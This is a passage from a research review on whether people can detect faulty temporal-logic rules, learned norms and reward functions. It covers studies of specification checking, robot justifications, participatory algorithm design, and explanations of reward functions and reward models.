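The most favourable result comes from a survey on hierarchical temporal logic, which splits a long formula into short ones arranged in levels. For example, one bottom-level formula might require a robot to pick up a circular block and then put it in place, another might require the same for a star-shaped block, and a top-level formula would put these subtasks in order. Luo and Liu (2024), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning for Multi-Robots under Hierarchical Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested whether this makes formulas easier to understand. They recruited 25 people online with a scientific or technical background and introduced them to temporal logic. For each of eight formulas, four standard and four hierarchical, participants then chose the matching English instruction from four options.

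Participants chose correctly 65.0% of the time with standard formulas and 86.3% with hierarchical ones, and took an average of 78 and 47 seconds respectively. However, Luo and Liu excluded the five participants who scored worst on these same questions, on the grounds that they did not understand temporal logic well enough, and this was bound to raise average accuracy. If those five were guessing and got a quarter of the answers right with both kinds of formula, the figures for all 25 participants would be 57% and 74%. Hierarchical formulas would then have an advantage of 17 points instead of 21, so the exclusion probably does not explain all of the difference. But 86.3% is not an estimate of how well people with this background understand hierarchical formulas.

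The survey task was also easier than finding a mistake, because one of the four instructions always matched the formula and participants could eliminate the others. They didn't have to decide whether a rule would do what its owner wanted, and they couldn't mistakenly approve a bad rule. Better organisation may well help people understand what a rule requires, but the route-drawing experiment suggests that they could still miss behaviour the rule permits.

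### How far do these results carry?

The capture-the-flag experiments were artificial, and Siu and colleagues say the results do not predict how well people would check real robots. The task was new to everyone, including the experts in formal methods, who seldom check specifications by hand. A warehouse manager reading rules for warehouse robots would know the building and what usually goes wrong there. Neither experiment tested people with this kind of knowledge, which could make a large difference.

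Training was brief in both experiments. The second offered more guidance than the first, but it lasted only one session, and there was little sign that drawing routes helped. In Greenman and colleagues' surveys, the researchers made fewer mistakes than the students, and experience also helped people who used Z. Long practice in looking for violations might therefore help more than a tutorial on logical symbols, as both teams suggest.

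The stakes were low, and participants lost no more by approving a bad rule than by rejecting a good one. A person responsible for a real robot would have much more to lose from approving a bad rule. Fear of an accident might only make people more likely to reject all rules, including good ones. It might also make them more careful, but drawing routes made participants spend more time without significantly improving their accuracy.

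Researchers wrote the rules for these experiments, but the worry is about rules that a system has learned, which may be harder to read. Siu and colleagues quote one from an earlier paper that imposes different requirements depending on whether one quantity stays below 1.69 between times 470 and 491. A reader probably couldn't tell from the formula whether 1.69 should have been 1.96. Other learned rules are obviously wrong, like the "always false" that Kasenberg and Scheutz's method returned in one of its tests. In the first experiment, half the rules were invalid, which may have kept people alert.

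Participants also knew exactly what the agent was supposed to achieve. Hurley and colleagues point out that winning a game stands in for intentions that are much harder to state, and that a computer could check such a simple goal automatically. A person checking a norm has to work out both what the norm permits and whether they would mind those things happening. If people struggle when the goal is this clear, they seem unlikely to do better with a vague one, unless familiarity with the subject makes up for the vagueness.

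A more serious limitation is that no group judged the agents without reading the rules. Even the control group in the second experiment saw them. The experiments therefore show that people who read a rule often misjudge it, but not whether reading the rule is better or worse than watching the agent play a few games.

### Rules written by language models

People increasingly use language models to turn plain-language requests into formal specifications, which makes it more important for people to check the specifications. *Feedback Makes Perfect* (2026) describes a system that helps them do this.

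The system translates each formula that a model writes back into precise English, so that users can compare it with what they meant and revise their request. An expert audit and a user study accompanied the system, and the paper concludes that precise feedback makes the outcome depend much less on how capable the model is. This conclusion is about the whole revision process, and a good final formula does not show how often people would reject a bad one. That rate is worth measuring separately, because a line-by-line English version did not help people in the capture-the-flag results.

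Other studies of machine-written specifications have measured different things. In *SpecSyn* (2026), 17 graduate students trained in the specification language rated, from 1 to 5, how well specifications captured what a program was meant to do. The ratings were favourable and the students largely agreed, but a shared bias towards approval would also produce agreement. In *Automatic Generation of Formal Specification and Verification Annotations Using LLMs* (2026), seven master's students wrote specifications faster and more successfully with a language model's help than without it. The exercises included tests that only a correct specification would pass, so the students did not have to find errors by reading.

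*AuXSpec* (2026) examines human checking more directly. Reviewers checked the formal specification and program in each of 300 reference problems against a description of what the program should do. Researchers also tried to prove mathematically that the parts of each problem were consistent with one another. The two methods together confirmed errors in 22 problems, or 7.3%, far below the share of invalid rules in the first capture-the-flag experiment. Fourteen problems had errors in the specification. Only three of these were found by both methods, and each method found errors that the other missed. Nobody had planted the errors, so there is no way to know how many both methods missed.

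## What has been tested about norms, including norms learned from people?

People who overlook a fault in a written rule might notice it when a robot explains an action it based on that rule. If the shopping robot comes home without something on the list, its owner can ask why, and the robot will cite the norms behind its decision. Kasenberg and colleagues built a system that gives such answers and asked people to rate them. Other researchers have studied whether these answers reduce blame, and a few have had people inspect or teach a system that learns from their own judgments. These studies provide much more evidence about trust than about whether people can spot a mistaken norm.

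### How the robot answers "why"

In Kasenberg and colleagues' scenario, the owner wants a pair of glasses and a watch, but the robot can afford only one of them. Its first rule is never to leave with an item it has not bought, and its second is to leave with as many of the items as possible. The first rule has priority, so the robot chooses the course of action with the fewest stolen items and compares the number of items left behind only to break ties.

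| Course of action | Items stolen (higher priority) | Items left behind (lower priority) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buy the glasses and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and leave | 0 | 1 |
| Buy the watch and steal the glasses | 1 | 0 |
| Leave with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot buys the glasses. When its owner asks a "why" question, it first checks whether the question rests on a false premise. If the owner asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses. It then checks whether the alternative was possible. If the owner asks why it didn't buy both items, it replies that it couldn't have.

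In all other cases, the robot constructs an alternative course of action and uses its rules to compare it with what it did. If the owner asks why it bought the glasses, the robot says that it could have avoided this without breaking more important rules, because buying the watch would have been just as good. Leaving with both items would have been worse, and the robot says that doing so would have broken more important rules. The owner can then ask how the robot would have done it, which rules it would have broken and why that would have been worse. The robot answers the last question by saying that leaving with glasses it has not bought is worse than leaving without the watch.

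The robot makes these comparisons using its own rules, and the system assumes that it has followed them as well as possible, so it never says that an alternative would have been better. Its answers could still expose some mistakes. If the robot reversed the ranking of the two rules and stole the second item, it would explain that leaving the item behind would have broken a more important rule, and most owners would object.

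An extra condition might be harder to find. Suppose the robot has learned the earlier norm, which forbids leaving with unbought goods only while staff are watching. The till is unattended, so the robot takes both items without paying. If its owner asks which rules it broke, it can truthfully say none. If the owner asks why it didn't leave the watch behind, it says that would have broken a more important rule and, if asked which one, names the duty to bring everything home. The faulty norm never comes up, because neither action breaks it. The owner would know that the robot had stolen something, but might conclude that it ranked the shopping list above the ban on theft. Moving the ban to the top would change nothing, because the norm doesn't cover this theft. To find the fault, the owner would have to ask the robot to list its rules and notice the clause about staff.

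The system can translate only simple formulas into English, those that say some combination of conditions always or eventually holds. It cannot translate a rule such as "keep vacuuming until the room is clean." Kasenberg and colleagues expected to extend the system to more formulas, but doubted that every formula could be expressed in coherent English.

### How people rated the answers

Kasenberg and colleagues recruited 90 online workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and obtained usable data from 89. Each person read five short conversations between a human and the robot. One group read the system's full answers. Another read answers with the same content but clumsy wording, produced by translating the rules almost symbol by symbol. A third read brief answers that the researchers had written, such as a statement that the alternative would have broken more important rules. These answers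 never named the rules.

After each conversation, people rated their agreement with three statements on a five-point scale. The F statistic compares differences between the groups with differences within them, and partial η² indicates how much of the variation in ratings the type of answer accounts for.

| Statement | F(2, 86) | p | Partial η² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I understand what the robot is trying to communicate | 14.26 | < .001 | .25 |
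| I understand how the robot makes decisions | 16.82 | < .001 | .28 |
| I trust this robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way | 5.70 | .005 | .12 |

The full answers scored significantly higher than both alternatives on the first two statements. On trust, they scored significantly higher than the clumsy answers (p = .004) but not the brief ones (p = .060). Kasenberg and colleagues had predicted that the full answers would score higher on trust than both, and they count this prediction as confirmed. A p value of .060 in groups of about 30 people is compatible with a real difference, but it does not meet the standard they set. The comparison with brief answers matters most for detection, because people can check a norm only if the robot names it.

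The study cannot show whether people would detect a mistaken norm, because the robot's norms, which the researchers wrote by hand, were always right. Participants did not have to predict what the robot would do, so those who claimed to understand its decisions may have misunderstood them. No group saw the robot's actions without an explanation.

The statement about trust would be a poor measure of detection even if some of the norms were wrong, because it is about the robot's ability to obey norms in a principled way. A robot that steals only when nobody is watching, because its norm permits this, is obeying its norm. A participant could correctly and strongly agree with the statement, yet miss the fault in the norm.

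### Justifications after a robot breaks a norm

*Stealing Is Wrong... and Too Hard to Pull Off Successfully* (Hanson, Briggs and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a 2023 study by Malle and Phillips of moral dilemmas in which a robot might break a norm whether it acted or not. According to the summary, justifications that appealed to moral principles reduced blame and preserved trust, but explanations that gave only the true cause of the robot's action did not.

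For example, a delivery robot might arrive late with someone's medicine because it stopped to help a person who had fallen. It could explain that its sensors had detected someone on the ground, or it could justify the delay by saying that helping an injured person matters more than arriving on time. Only the second answer shows how the robot ranks its norms.

*The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* (Phillips and Malle, 2025) reports three further experiments with 3,596 participants in total. Justifications again reduced disapproval and restored the robot's perceived trustworthiness more than mere explanations did, even when people disagreed morally with what the robot had done. Phillips and Malle conclude that people blame the robot for the particular action but believe it can generally make trustworthy decisions.

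Their experiments did not test detection, but they suggest what might happen if the robot cited a wrong norm or ranked its norms wrongly. People would probably still object to the action, and the justification would help them work out which priority had led to it. But they might also trust the robot more in other situations, where the same priority would lead to more bad decisions. If the delivery robot's owner thinks the medicine was more urgent, hearing the robot's reason could reveal the disagreement but also make the owner less worried about it.

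It can be sensible to trust a robot while disagreeing with its choice. Someone who would have chosen differently in a dilemma may still think that the robot weighed the right considerations. It would be a mistake to give the same trust to a robot that had inferred its priorities wrongly and ended up with ones nobody wanted it to have. Ratings of blame and trust cannot show whether people would tell these situations apart.

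People do not accept every reason a robot gives. Vonasch and coauthors repeated an earlier experiment in which someone offers people a cookie and $2, and justifies the offer by mentioning past occasions of eating cookies with friends. When a robot gave this reason, people found it implausible, suspected hidden costs, trusted the robot less and accepted the offer less often. But a justification that cites a mistaken norm may sound ordinary. For example, a shopping robot that has just stolen something could say, "I had to bring home everything on the list."

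### Refusing a command

A robot can also reveal its norms by refusing a request. Hanson and colleagues studied which reasons people want to hear when a request is both wrong and difficult for the robot. They showed 97 American adults videos in which someone tells a small humanoid robot to push, drop or throw a cup onto a sleeping person. The cup is empty or contains water or hot coffee. Participants knew beforehand that pushing would be somewhat challenging for the robot and that throwing would be nearly impossible.

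Each participant saw three of the nine possible requests. After each one, they watched four refusals and chose the one they preferred. Of the 291 choices, 132 were for a refusal that said only that the act would be wrong, 126 for one that also mentioned the chance of failure, 13 for one that mentioned only the chance of failure, and 20 for one that gave no reason. In total, 89% of the chosen refusals said that the act would be wrong. The analysis found strong evidence that neither the seriousness nor the difficulty of the request affected people's choices.

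Some participants who wanted both reasons thought that a robot should share its full reasoning so that people could oversee it. Others thought that its throwing ability should not affect whether it throws liquid at an unsuspecting person. But participants already had grounds to support the refusals they were choosing between. On a seven-point scale of wrongness, even the requests involving an empty cup averaged 4.7, and those involving hot coffee averaged 6.5. Participants did not have to judge whether the robot had refused for a bad reason.

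Suppose a hospital robot has learned never to carry a drink to someone who is lying down, and refuses to take water to a patient in bed. If it says only that it can't, or that its arms are too weak, the staff may call a repair engineer. If it says that giving a drink to someone lying down would be wrong, they can see what it has learned and dispute it. People's preference for hearing the norm would be useful here, but Hanson and colleagues' experiment does not show how many would dispute a norm that sounded reasonable. Some might adopt the norm themselves. Hanson and colleagues cite work by Jackson and Williams showing that robots can unintentionally weaken people's own moral norms.

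Refusals also reveal a mistaken norm only when it forbids too much. The shopping robot's norm forbids too little. If the robot couldn't afford some goods and no shop staff were in sight, it would have no reason to refuse an order to bring them home.

### Models of people's own judgments

In the studies described so far, researchers wrote either the robots' norms or what the robots said. *WeBuildAI* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2019) comes closer to testing learned norms, because participants inspected models that an algorithm had inferred from their choices. The researchers worked for a year with 412 Food Rescue, a Pittsburgh nonprofit that sends surplus food from shops and other donors to organisations that can use it. The nonprofit wanted an algorithm to recommend recipients, and had to decide how to balance need against travel time.

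The 23 participants, counting a couple who took part together as one, were employees, volunteers, donors and staff at recipient organisations. Each first made 40 to 50 choices between two possible recipients. The descriptions included the travel time, the poverty rate in the area, the size of the organisation and the time since it last received a donation. An algorithm then inferred a weight for each factor, so that a recipient's score was a weighted sum, like the linear rewards described earlier. In this model, a person's impression of each recipient varies around its score, and the person picks whichever recipient seems better at that moment, so some choices can be inconsistent.

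Participants could also write their own scoring rules by giving points to each factor. They tried these rules on a few pairs of recipients and adjusted them. Afterwards, 13 people made another 50 to 100 choices so that the algorithm could update their learned models.

Fifteen participants compared their two models. They first answered 50 questions that the algorithm had not learned from. Lee and colleagues then showed them graphs of how each model scored each factor, without revealing which model was which. A researcher went through every case in which the models' answers differed from each other or from the participant's, and showed how each model had reached its scores. Ten people chose the learned model as better representing their beliefs, and five chose the rules they had written.

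Four of those five thought their own rules were better at weighing what mattered to them and ignoring what did not. Lee and colleagues explain that the learned models contained rules these people disagreed with, such as giving steadily more weight to larger organisations. This is the clearest case in the research on norms of people examining and rejecting something a system had learned from them. They corrected the problem by using the rules they had written instead.

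One volunteer noticed a problem before anyone explained the learned model. While writing scoring rules, the volunteer realised that they had sometimes favoured small organisations and sometimes large ones. They decided that size should not matter and answered a new set of questions to retrain the algorithm. The fault was in the volunteer's first answers, which the algorithm might have learned quite accurately.

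We can't tell from the study how good people are at finding such faults. Some of the ten people who accepted their learned models may have missed errors, and there was no independent way to check. Participants had to choose one of the two models and could not reject both. They saw the graphs together with examples and figures for how often the models agreed. No group judged the models without the graphs, so we can't tell which part helped. Many participants had also finished the learned model most recently, and it might have suited them better for that reason alone.

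For the 14 participants with complete data, the learned models correctly predicted between 56% and 94% of the new answers, averaging 83%. The handwritten rules averaged 78%. Guessing would have scored about 50%, so the worst model had captured very little of its participant's judgment.

Eight of the 23 participants left the study before they could compare their models. Lee and colleagues still included these people's learned models in the final algorithm, which combined rankings from every participant's model. More than a third of the models it combined therefore lacked their owners' approval. The models did predict these participants' choices fairly well, with an average accuracy of 82% on choices held back from training.

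Participants became more positive about algorithms as the project went on. One volunteer who had doubted that an algorithm could handle such decisions came to trust it "wholeheartedly" after seeing how the models worked and performed. That trust may have been reasonable, since the volunteer had watched the models make correct predictions. But the study measured trust and fairness through interviews, which cannot show whether participants also became better at recognising a bad model.

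### Wrong by whose judgment?

Some participants in the food rescue project sometimes contradicted their own earlier answers, which makes it hard to say which models were mistaken. The director of a shelter and food pantry centre chose his handwritten rules over his learned model, although the rules predicted only 76% of his answers and the model predicted 90%. He believed that a policy should follow from principles and did not trust his case-by-case choices. If researchers had scored the models by predictive accuracy, they would have marked his decision as an error.

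An employee of the nonprofit instead chose the learned model because it reflected what she considered most important in practice, although she liked the idealism of her written rules. Those rules emphasised poverty and income, but when she chose between particular recipients, she thought about daily operations and gave more weight to travel time. Lee and colleagues suggest that the method of asking may influence the beliefs people express, because abstract rules may encourage idealism while concrete choices remind people of practical limits and real organisations.

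It would be tempting to treat a person's final choice as correct by definition, but then nobody could ever approve a mistaken model. Nor can researchers simply compare models by their predictions. Suppose that a person's answers match their considered view 90% of the time, with random slips in the rest. If they answer the same question twice, the two answers will agree only 82% of the time:

0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82

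A model that captured the person's considered view perfectly would predict 90% of their answers. Now suppose that a second model has a faulty weight that leads it to the wrong recipient in one case out of 20. It would predict 86% of the answers:

0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.86

In a 50-question test, the two models would disagree on only two or three questions, too few to establish which is better. Lee and colleagues' method partly avoids this problem because it highlights cases where models disagree and lets people reconsider their answers.

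People also disagree with one another. Some of the nonprofit's employees favoured medium-sized organisations, and others favoured large ones. If researchers showed them a rule that favours large organisations and half rejected it, each employee might have judged it correctly by their own standard, so counting the rejections as detections or as false alarms would be arbitrary.

Combining people's views also makes it harder to say what counts as an error, because the resulting compromise may not match anyone's own view. Participants on average wanted the nonprofit's employees to have 46% of the influence on the final algorithm, recipient organisations 24%, volunteers 19% and donors 11%. One volunteer noticed that the employees gave little weight to poverty, income and access to food, which mattered most to her. She still considered the algorithm fair because everyone had contributed, but she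 trusted the nonprofit less. She understood the explanation and disliked part of what she saw, but it would be odd to say that she had found an error in the algorithm.

The algorithm can also be judged against the organisation's own aims. Lee and colleagues applied it to 1,760 past donations and compared its choices with those of the human dispatchers. The algorithm distributed food more evenly and to poorer areas, with a median poverty rate of 21.6% instead of 18.3%. The median trip was also slightly shorter, at 5.5 miles instead of 6.15. This is good evidence that the algorithm would make distribution fairer, but an algorithm can do that while misrepresenting some of the people whose views it is supposed to combine.

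A future study could measure detection more directly by first letting participants revise a model until they approve it. Some days later, researchers would show half the participants the same model and the other half a version with one important change, such as a reversed weight for poverty, and ask whether the model still represented their views. The share who said no would be the detection rate among those shown the changed version and the false alarm rate among the others, which would include people who had changed their minds. Researchers would also need a group that saw the model's choices without graphs or other explanations.

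### Teaching norms to a robot

People can correct a robot while it is still learning. In *Calibrated Human-Robot Teaching* (2023), participants taught a simulated robot to behave appropriately in a healthcare setting. People naturally mix several methods when they train a novice, but most systems that learn from people accept only one, such as instructions or rewards. In *When People Teach a Robot, They Systematically Choose Their Strategies*, Chi and Malle (2023) found that people switch between telling a robot what to do and evaluating what it has done, depending on its recent performance, its overall progress and how much they have come to trust it.

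Teachers who adjust to a robot's performance must notice at least some of its bad actions, but they may not notice the bad norm behind them. Suppose a teacher praises a robot for speaking quietly near sleeping patients. All the patients sleep with the lights off, so the robot learns to speak quietly in dark rooms. The teacher will see only good behaviour until the robot wakes someone napping in daylight. Even then, the teacher might treat this as a single lapse and tell the robot to be quiet near that patient. An explanation that mentioned the lights could help the teacher correct the norm itself.

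In later experiments, Chi and Malle (2024, *Interactive Human-Robot Teaching Recovers and Builds Trust, Even With Imperfect Learners*) found that interactive teaching restored and increased people's trust in a robot, even when it learned imperfectly. This might encourage people to keep teaching until the robot improves. It could also make them more willing to approve whatever the robot has learned, because they have put effort into the training and seen some progress. Comparing teachers' judgments of mistaken and correct norms with those of people who had not taught the robot would help separate these effects.

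### Principles extracted from preferences

Language models can also make learned norms readable by turning many examples of people choosing between two answers into short principles that account for the choices. A principle such as "Prefer the answer that admits uncertainty" is much easier to read than a list of numerical weights, and a reader may be able to tell at once whether they agree with it.

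A principle can describe people's choices accurately and still be a bad norm. If people often pick longer answers because these look more thorough, an accurate summary of their choices might include "prefer the longer answer", which few people would endorse as a general rule. A summary might instead describe the same habit as "prefer the more thorough answer", which sounds better but would hide the fault from anyone checking the principles. Testing how well the principles predict further choices would not reveal either problem, so people have to judge the principles themselves.

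No published experiment, including those from 2025 and 2026, appears to have asked people to pick out bad principles from a set extracted in this way. For norms that a system learned from people by other methods, no study appears to have compared how often people rejected correct and mistaken norms with and without an explanation. The experiments on justifications also don't appear to have included a robot that defended its behavior by citing a norm it had learned wrongly.

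Much of the material for such an experiment already exists. Kasenberg and Scheutz's learning method produced the mistaken rule "the room is always clean" from a cleaning robot's behaviour, and a system by Kasenberg and colleagues can state rules of this simple form in English and answer questions about them. Researchers could tell people what the robot's owner wanted, show them answers based on the mistaken rule and answers based on correct rules, and ask which robots they would let into the house.

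## Do descriptions of a reward function help people see what it rewards?

A reward function can be as short as four numbers, but to understand what it rewards, a person has to work out how an agent would behave to maximize its reward. People with years of training often get this wrong.

### Experts who wrote faulty rewards

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people who had studied or used reinforcement learning, mostly doctoral students, to train an agent in a small grid world. The grid has food in one corner and water in another, and the agent should spend as many of its 200 steps as possible not hungry. It can eat only at the food and only when it isn't thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. Participants wrote a reward function by giving a number to each combination of hunger and thirst. One simple correct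 answer is 1 whenever the agent is not hungry and 0 otherwise.

Sixteen of the 30 participants (53%) submitted a reward function that failed to encode the task. With each of these, in at least one layout, an agent that maximised the submitted reward would do worse at avoiding hunger than one that maximised the simple correct reward. Twenty-five of the 30 reward functions worked when the food and water were in adjacent corners, but only 14 worked when they were in opposite corners.

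One participant submitted these numbers:

| The agent is | Reward per step |
| --- | --- |
| hungry and thirsty | −1.0 |
| hungry, not thirsty | 0.3 |
| thirsty, not hungry | −0.35 |
| neither | 1.0 |

The best policy for this reward is to stand by the water and drink indefinitely, even though each number looks reasonable. Suppose the food and water are nine steps apart, the longest distance in the smaller of the study's two grids. An agent at the food earns 1 point a step for about ten steps until it becomes thirsty. It then loses 1 point a step on the way to the water and earns 0.3 a step on the way back. That totals roughly 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 a step. An agent that stays at the water earns 0.3 a step, or about 0.18 if it is thirsty for one step in every 11.

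When Booth and colleagues asked participants to think aloud, most (83%) treated the reward as a rating of how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned that rewards add up over time. Booth and colleagues consider this the main cause of the faulty rewards. A reviewer who read the table the same way, one line at a time, would probably approve it.

Participants trained at least three agents each, and half noticed an error and changed their reward because of it. But the food and water moved between training runs, and a faulty reward could look fine in an easy layout. Some participants may also have cared more about quick learning than about stating the task correctly, because a $10 bonus depended on how well their agent performed. The study shows how often trained people write and submit a faulty reward, which is not quite the same as how often they would approve one that a system had learned.

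### Choosing the better of two rewards

*Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) came closer to testing this. The study took reward functions written by Booth and colleagues' participants, along with rescaled versions, and showed them in pairs to 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The practitioners also saw an expert's ranking of 12 examples of the agent's behaviour, with video clips, and had to choose the reward function that better matched the expert's preferences.

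With only this information, the 11 participants chose the reward that trained better agents 65% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Six of them did no better than chance. One participant found it "very hard to just look at the reward function and guess what will happen."

In another condition, participants also saw a score for how well each reward agreed with the expert's ranking. Muslimani and colleagues illustrate the score with a car. A reward function gives 10 points for a safe trip, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. A driving style that ends safely 90% of the time and in a crash 10% of the time is then worth:

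0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 4

The reward therefore ranks this risky driving above staying parked, while most people would rank staying parked higher. The four options make six pairs, and the reward's ranking matches the human ranking on five of them. When there are no ties, the score is the number of matching pairs minus the number of mismatched pairs, divided by the total number of pairs, so here it is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Scores range from −1 for a reversed ranking to 1 for a perfect match.

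Participants chose the better reward 93% of the time with these scores, and 95% of the time when they also had a chart of the two rankings. This experiment does test whether people can evaluate a reward, since one reward in each pair served the expert's purpose less well. A bias towards accepting rewards couldn't affect the results, because participants could not approve both. But this also means we can't tell how many would have rejected a faulty reward shown on its own.

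Participants could also rely on the scores, picking the higher number without understanding either reward. The scores depend on someone first ranking the agent's behaviour correctly. In this study the ranking had no mistakes because the researchers calculated it from the true aim of the task. Real rankings may be less reliable, and seeing figures calculated from the reward first may affect how people rank. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, 2025) investigated whether showing people quantities calculated from a reward function could bring their stated preferences closer to the model that a learning algorithm assumes. This could make training more accurate, but someone checking a learned reward would be wise to rank the behaviour before seeing these figures.

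### Stating the weights or showing the behaviour

People can learn from an alignment score that something is wrong, but not what is wrong. Explanations of the reward itself could show them. In *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration*, Sanneman and Shah (2021) divided these explanations into those that describe the reward's features and their weights, and those that show what the reward leads an agent to do.

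| Explanation | What people see |
| --- | --- |
| *Features and weights* | |
| Full reward | every feature and its weight |
| Subset | the most important features and their weights |
| Abstraction | broader features that combine several others, such as "safety" |
| *Behaviour* | |
| Trajectories | the best and worst courses of action under the reward |
| Policy summary | what the agent does where a wrong choice would cost it most |
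| Reward decomposition | how much of each kind of reward an action should bring |

Sanneman and Shah expected weights to work better in simple domains and behaviour in complex ones. They distinguished four kinds of complexity: the reward may have many features, the features may be hard to interpret, the environment may be large or continuous, or the person may have other tasks to do at the same time.

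A later study by the same team, *An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (2022), varied the number of features in the reward. When there were more features, people understood the reward less well and found it more work. But stating the reward directly was effective whether there were few features or many. Abstractions came second, and in the complex settings they also reduced people's workload and got better ratings. Contrary to expectation, showing behaviour did not become more effective than stating the reward as features were added. It might still do so when the features themselves are obscure, because a list of weights is no use to someone who doesn't know what "feature 37" measures.

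Part of the advantage of stating the reward may come from how Sanneman and Shah measure understanding. Their 2021 design has four tests. In the first, people describe in their own words what the robot's reward depends on and how much. In the second, they pick the reward's features from a list and weight them. Someone who has just read the weights has a clear advantage on both. The other two tests are about behaviour. People choose the best of several trajectories in one, and demonstrate the best trajectory themselves in the other. The score for a demonstration is the share of the maximum possible reward it would earn.

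### Recalling a reward and judging it

All four tests treat the robot's reward as the right answer, so they measure how well people know a reward and not whether they would approve of it. The formula for the first two tests makes this clear:

score = |H ∩ R| / |H ∪ R|

R is the set of the robot's features and their pairwise rankings, and H is the set the person gives. The score is the number of items the two sets share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them.

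If a car has wrongly learned to value speed above avoiding collisions, and both above staying in the middle lane, R contains three features and three rankings. A participant who memorises all six items scores 1, whether or not they realise that the car is dangerous. A participant who assumes that the car puts safety first misses the error and gets one ranking backwards, but still scores 0.71, because their answer and R share five of the seven distinct items they contain between them.

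Recall still matters, because the participant who got the ranking backwards had no reason to object. But it isn't enough, since the experts in the hungry-and-thirsty world knew all four of their numbers, having just written them, and still didn't foresee the behaviour those numbers would lead to. *Transparent Value Alignment* (Sanneman, 2023) similarly found that people's results on measures of this kind reflected two components: how closely a person's features and weights matched the agent's, and how closely the behaviour they expected matched the agent's.

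Of the four tests, demonstrating the best behaviour is probably the most promising for finding errors. To do well with the faulty reward above, a participant would have to steer the agent to the water and leave it there, and might then realise that the agent would go hungry.

Like a short rule summary, an abstraction such as "values paying for goods" could leave out the shopping robot's condition about staff watching. Sanneman concludes that abstractions can balance giving people complete information against limiting their workload, but that the right ones depend on the domain, the context and the user. Sanneman and Tucker (2024) generate abstractions automatically and study how people's understanding relates to distortion, which reflects how well the original features can be predicted from the abstraction. An abstraction could have low distortion overall and still omit the detail that matters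 in an unattended shop.

### Reward bars

Reward decomposition keeps the different kinds of reward separate. An agent normally estimates one number for each action, the total reward it can expect from then on. With decomposition, it makes a separate estimate for each kind of reward and adds them up:

Q(s, a) = Q₁(s, a) + Q₂(s, a) + … + Qₙ(s, a)

Here s is the situation, a is the action and each Q on the right is the expected future reward of one kind. A reward bar is a picture of one of these estimates. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (Anderson, Dodge and colleagues, 2019), the agent controls a tank in a simple strategy game. It gains points for damaging or destroying enemies and loses them when it or its friends suffer damage. With invented figures, the bars for two possible targets might be:

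| Expected future points | Attack big fort | Attack small fort |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Damaging enemy forts | 70 | 45 |
| Destroying enemy forts | 120 | 110 |
| Damage to friendly forts | −60 | −10 |
| Total | 130 | 145 |

The agent attacks the small fort. The totals would show only that it prefers this target by 15 points. The bars show that it gives up 35 points from enemies to avoid losing 50 points from harm to its friends.

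The experiment had 124 participants with no training in AI, most of whom had played strategy games. At each of 14 decisions, they predicted which target the agent would attack and then saw what it did. One group saw nothing else. A second group also saw reward bars, a third saw saliency maps (which highlight the objects that most affect the agent's estimates), and a fourth saw both. At the end, participants described how the agent made decisions. They could earn full marks by saying that it acts consistently, tries to maximise its score, attacks enemies instead of friends, and prefers large, healthy targets.

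Only the group that saw both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than the group that saw no explanation (F(1, 59) = 8.37, p = .005). When Anderson and colleagues pooled everyone who had seen reward bars, with or without maps, these participants also scored higher than the rest (p = .012). The same comparison for saliency maps was not significant (p = .086). The pooled result is weak evidence that reward bars help on their own, because it includes the group that saw both explanations.

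Seeing both explanations also placed a disproportionately high mental load on participants, according to a longer account of the experiment, *Mental Models of Mere Mortals with Explanations of Reinforcement Learning* (2020). At three of the 14 decisions, this group made the least accurate predictions and the group without explanations made the most accurate ones.

The agent learned from the game's own points, so none of the rewards was mistaken, and participants who described its objective well were describing a correct one. But its estimates contained an unintended error. In training, the agent sometimes chose actions at random, including attacks on its friends, and its estimates took these accidents into account. The random actions stopped after training but the estimates stayed the same, so the bars showed large predicted losses from harming friends even when the agent was about to attack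 an enemy.

Eight participants pointed out this "paranoia" in their descriptions, and all eight had seen reward bars. If the bars had made no difference, the chance of this would have been about 1 in 250. Anderson and colleagues picked out this pattern after reading the answers, so a new experiment is needed to confirm it. It is still the best sign in this research that a description of rewards can reveal a fault that behaviour hides, though a modest one, because about seven in eight of the roughly 60 people who saw the bars didn't mention the problem. Participants also answered questions about misbehaviour after each decision, but the experiment's main measures were their predictions and descriptions, which can't be used to calculate a false alarm rate.

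The same episode shows that reward bars combine what the agent values with what it expects to happen. A bar of −60 could mean that the agent expects a certain loss of 60 points, or that it sees a 10% chance of losing 600. Someone checking whether the agent cares enough about its friends can't tell which from the bar alone. Bars do have one advantage over saliency maps. *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2022) notes that bars come from the estimates the agent uses to decide, whereas researchers compute saliency maps afterwards, and the maps may not accurately reflect how the agent decides.

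### Reward models for language models

Developers of language models often train them with a reward model, a neural network that learns from people's choices between answers and then gives each new answer a single score. A reward model is a learned objective, and *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of reward models, describes most of them as black boxes. Some designs split the score into dimensions such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, but the separate scores can reveal only the preferences that the designers thought to include.

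In *RewardExplainer*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to describe in plain words what a reward model favours. They checked each description by rewriting answers. If the description is right, adding the behaviour it mentions to the lower-scoring answer should raise that answer's score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer should lower its score. After training, 38% to 48% of the descriptions passed both checks, depending on the models. When GPT-4o wrote the descriptions directly, 35% to 38% passed.

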